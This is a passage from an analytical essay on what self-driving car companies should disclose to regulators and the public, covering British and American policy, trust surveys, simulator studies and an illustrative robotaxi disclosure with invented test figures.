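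Stilgoe argues that if cars learn better as fleets, responsible companies should share what their fleets learn. This mostly supports sharing among companies and regulators, much of which could happen in a closed exchange that the public never sees. The benefit also depends on what the companies share. A rival with different cameras at a different height might gain little from Tesla's raw images, but it could easily test its own cars using a description of the scenario, a pale trailer across the road under a bright sky.

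Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated vehicle safety, told Congress that in every industry he had worked with, safety happened only where there was transparency and accountability (Koopman, 2023). His claim is based on his own experience, not on a measured effect, but the Cruise case is consistent with it.

### Britain's recommendations and its Automated Vehicles Act

Stilgoe was one of two academics who advised on *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK Government advisory body. The Centre interviewed 32 experts and recommended disclosing different information to different readers.

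Companies would tell the approving authority how well their training data fit the ODD, and would report again if the ODD changed substantially. They would also have to tell the authority if the software treats groups such as children and adults differently. They would design each car so that someone could reconstruct the key decisions it made before a collision or near miss, and would give that explanation to investigators. The public would get a readable summary of the safety case that clearly states what the car can and can't do. The regulator would also report regularly to the public on how safe the cars have been.

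Under this plan, the public wouldn't necessarily see the report on training data. Sending the detail to the authority makes some sense because officials, unlike newspaper readers, can ask follow-up questions. But an official might overlook a gap in the data that a group of wheelchair users would notice at once, and publishing a short account of the data would cost the company very little.

The UK Government report also has a rule of thumb for updates. A company would have to revise its safety case report if an update changed the priorities between the car's rules in a way that might shift risk from one group of road users to another, but not if the update only saved energy. Waymo's school bus correction of November 2025 changed the car's priorities, so it would clearly need a revised report. The August release that caused the problem is less clear, because the priorities shifted only as a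 side effect that Waymo hadn't noticed.

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. It requires the government to monitor how they perform and publish reports, and creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information or to withhold required information. The offence is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's incomplete reporting.

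The Act itself doesn't require companies to publish a summary of the safety case or a description of their training data, so its rules on being honest with officials are stricter than its rules on informing the public. Much of the scheme depends on later regulations, which could add such duties. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

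### AV STEP, proposed and withdrawn

The closest American equivalent was AV STEP, a voluntary national programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025. A company would describe its operations and have an independent assessor examine its safety case. NHTSA would then set conditions and publish much of the application and of the company's later reports. Admission would show that the company had followed a well-documented process, but it would not show that its cars were safe.

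The plan for updates was more precise than Britain's. Each company would agree with NHTSA on thresholds above which it had to report a change. Any such change would need an assessor's opinion on whether it affected the earlier assessment. The company would have to give seven days' notice of a change that didn't affect the assessment and wait for NHTSA's written approval of one that did.

Companies would also have reported the traffic violations they knew about, whether or not the police had issued a ticket. These would have included the times Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, although none of those incidents was a crash. But companies would not have had to search for violations, so one that monitored its fleet carefully would have reported more than one that didn't.

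NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. It had hoped to oversee a large share of automated driving but concluded from the comments that few companies would join, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. Commenters also had doubts about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be compulsory.

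The low interest in AV STEP is better evidence against a voluntary scheme than against disclosure. A company whose vehicles met the existing standards could already put them on the road without joining, so it had little to gain except publicity, and joining meant more paperwork. Other companies stood to gain mainly an easier route to an exemption from those standards, but NHTSA had since made exemptions quicker to get by other means, as described in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

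NHTSA must still publish a notice of each application for a general exemption, invite comments and publish its decision, but this covers only vehicles that don't meet an existing standard. A permanent rule on incident reporting is also in progress, according to Venable, but federal law doesn't require a company to publish how its cars learned or how they did in tests.

### What surveys measure

Supporters of disclosure often say that it will build public trust, which is low in the United States. AAA polled Americans in January 2025, according to CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025). Of 888 respondents, 13% would trust riding in a self-driving car, 61% were afraid to ride in one and 26% were unsure (InsideEVs).

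The share of respondents who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in a year. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the earlier poll was about as large, the rise is only slightly bigger than chance would be likely to produce.

The share of drivers afraid to ride in self-driving cars has varied more. In May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash, 73% told AAA they would be too afraid, up from 63% in late 2017 (Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018)). The figure was 55% in 2022 and 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet.

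Few of these answers can come from experience, since even in early 2026 only about one in 14 of the 8,567 American adults whom Batur and Pendyala describe had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. News coverage probably explains more of the change in opinion than anything the companies have published. Opinion may have softened since AAA's poll, as Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*.

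AAA asked about fear and trust. The Driverless Futures survey, from a research project that Stilgoe led, asked 4,860 members of the British public what they wanted to know. The UK Government report gives these results:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies "must be able to explain the actions taken by their vehicles" | 91% agreed |
| After a collision, "all data must be made available to investigators" | 92% agreed |
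| Companies should have to "make public the full details of how their AI systems work" | 68% preferred this |
| Companies should be able to "keep private the details" | 12% preferred this |

People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable and mention no drawbacks, so the first two results are probably too high. The choice between publishing and keeping private is better evidence, because respondents had to weigh one against the other. Even so, "full details" is vague and, taken literally, would include millions of network weights, which would be meaningless to a passenger. The survey shows that people want openness, but not which facts they would use.

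### Trust and trustworthiness

A car is trustworthy if it drives safely and trusted if people are willing to rely on it, and it can be one without being the other. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than average drivers do, yet 53% of drivers in AAA's poll said they wouldn't choose to ride in a robotaxi (eDriving). A Tesla owner who falls asleep with a supervised system switched on is trusting the car to do more than it can do safely.

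Disclosure should make people's trust in a car match how trustworthy the car is, which can mean lowering that trust. Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of whether disclosure works.

Two driving-simulator experiments suggest how this might happen. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, Helldin and colleagues (2013) put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One of two groups saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope. Drivers with the display trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road, but on average they took control faster when they needed to. They seem to have used the display to judge when the car needed watching.

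In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages on 64 drivers whose simulated car braked by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove worse. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the messages most. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about it.

So information can improve people's decisions while making them less comfortable, and a company that judged its disclosures by customer satisfaction might drop the most useful ones. But both experiments tested live messages to drivers who could take over. A robotaxi passenger can only decide whether to get in, and a pedestrian doesn't have that choice, so the results are weak evidence of how a published document would affect people.

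Disclosure could also make people trust self-driving cars less than they should. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), Slotkin argues that people overrate their own driving, and that this slows the adoption of cars that could save many lives. A list of a robotaxi's failures might then lead someone to drive home when the robotaxi would be safer. The remedy is to print the figure for human drivers beside the car's wherever one exists. Such figures exist for crashes, but researchers would first have to measure how well people detect a child at night.

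### Secrecy, gaming, security and readers

Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold raw images, network weights and the design of the planning software, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of wheelchair users in a test. A competitor could use that number to see where the company is weak, but not to copy its technology. The main difficulty is that a company that publishes its gaps looks worse than one that doesn't. Companies would therefore have to disclose the same things at the same time, which in practice means a legal duty to do so.

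For more sensitive material, companies could use an intermediary. The UK Government report describes APROCONE, a platform on which Airbus, Rolls-Royce and others design aircraft together while each partner controls which of its data the others see.

Developers can also train a car on any test they know about. A regulator can publish the kinds of scenario and the results but keep half of the exact scenarios secret. Suppose a car fails 1 of 500 published scenarios and 20 of 500 similar secret ones. If both sets were equally hard, chance would almost never produce that gap, so the regulator would know that the developer had tuned the car to the published half. The regulator would have to replace the secret scenarios regularly, because each round of testing reveals something about them.

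For security reasons, disclosure rules should treat weaknesses that people meet by accident differently from attacks that someone has to construct. If a car detects pedestrians late when they wear reflective strips, road workers are in danger whether or not anyone publishes the weakness, and few criminals would find it useful. Precise instructions for a sticker that hides a stop sign could help an attacker, so the usual computer security practice of telling the manufacturer first and publishing after a repair would work well for them. Published weaknesses must not be used to blame victims. The UK Government report recommends that companies never require vulnerable road users to wear or carry anything to make themselves visible to the cars.

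Few people can read the data themselves, so most rely on others to interpret it. Car buyers, for example, look at crash-test stars without studying the measurements. Insurers, journalists and disability groups could interpret perception tests for the public in a similar way, but they would need every company to use the same headings. According to Connected Automated Driving, an international standard that classifies what to disclose about an AI system, ISO/IEC 12792, was close to publication in June 2025, but it isn't specific to cars. Standard methods for tracing an automated car's decisions were still missing.

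### A one-page disclosure for an imaginary robotaxi

A disclosure could fit on a page. The example below uses invented figures for a driverless taxi like the one in the section on the ISO standards.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Version 12, in service since 1 September |
| Where it drives | One city, at up to 50 km/h, day and night. It stops service in dense fog, snow and floods |
| Training data | 2 million images, 90% of them from this city and 12% taken at night |
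| Known gaps | Few wheelchair users. No snow |
| Labelling rules | People on foot, in wheelchairs, on skateboards or pushing bicycles are pedestrians. People inside vehicles are not. Outside checkers found errors in 2% of 3,000 labels |
| Use at night | 45% of the fleet's encounters with pedestrians |
| Changes since version 11 | More training images of children. A shorter wait before driving round a stopped vehicle |
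| Tests of the changes | Replay of 10,000 recorded encounters, 14 of them with stopped school buses. No new failures |
| Safety case | Main claim: the taxi detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians in time, in every group tested. Assessor: a firm that the developer chose and paid |

The page would also give the test results by group. The last column here is what a reader could work out from them.

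| Group | Encounters | Missed or detected too late | Highest miss rate that fits, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 40,000 | 12 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Adults at night | 9,000 | 9 | 1 in 570 |
| Children by day | 3,000 | 3 | 1 in 390 |
| Children at night | 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Wheelchair users | 60 | 0 | 1 in 20 |

For the groups with no misses, the last column is 3/n. With misses, the numerator rises to 7.8 for three, 15.7 for nine and 19.4 for twelve.

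The developer claims a miss rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 in every group, but the tests support this only for adults by day. The combined results look reassuring, with 24 misses in 52,360 encounters, or about 1 in 2,200, but they don't show that every group meets the limit. A group of wheelchair users could point out that supporting the claim about them would take 3,000 encounters without a miss, and that the tests included only 60 encounters with wheelchair users.

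The line on night use also allows a check on the test's miss rate. Only 18% of the adults in the test appeared at night, compared with 45% of pedestrians in service. The test gives an overall miss rate for adults of about 1 in 2,300. Weighting the results for the hours when the taxis actually meet people raises that rate by more than 40%, to about 1 in 1,600.

A school district reading the page would notice that the new version waits less time before driving round a stopped vehicle, which might be a school bus. Fourteen replays without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five, so the district could ask for several hundred more before the schools reopen. Austin had no such page in August 2025.

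A passenger needs none of this arithmetic to learn that the taxi won't come in snow.

Readers could not tell from the page whether the figures are true. The developer might, for example, have counted only the pedestrians visible in its own recordings. Outside audits of a random sample would help, as would a criminal offence like the one in the British Act. The page also covers only what the developer thought to test. It has no line for clothing, so a reader who knew about the track tests with reflective strips would have to write to the developer to ask about it.
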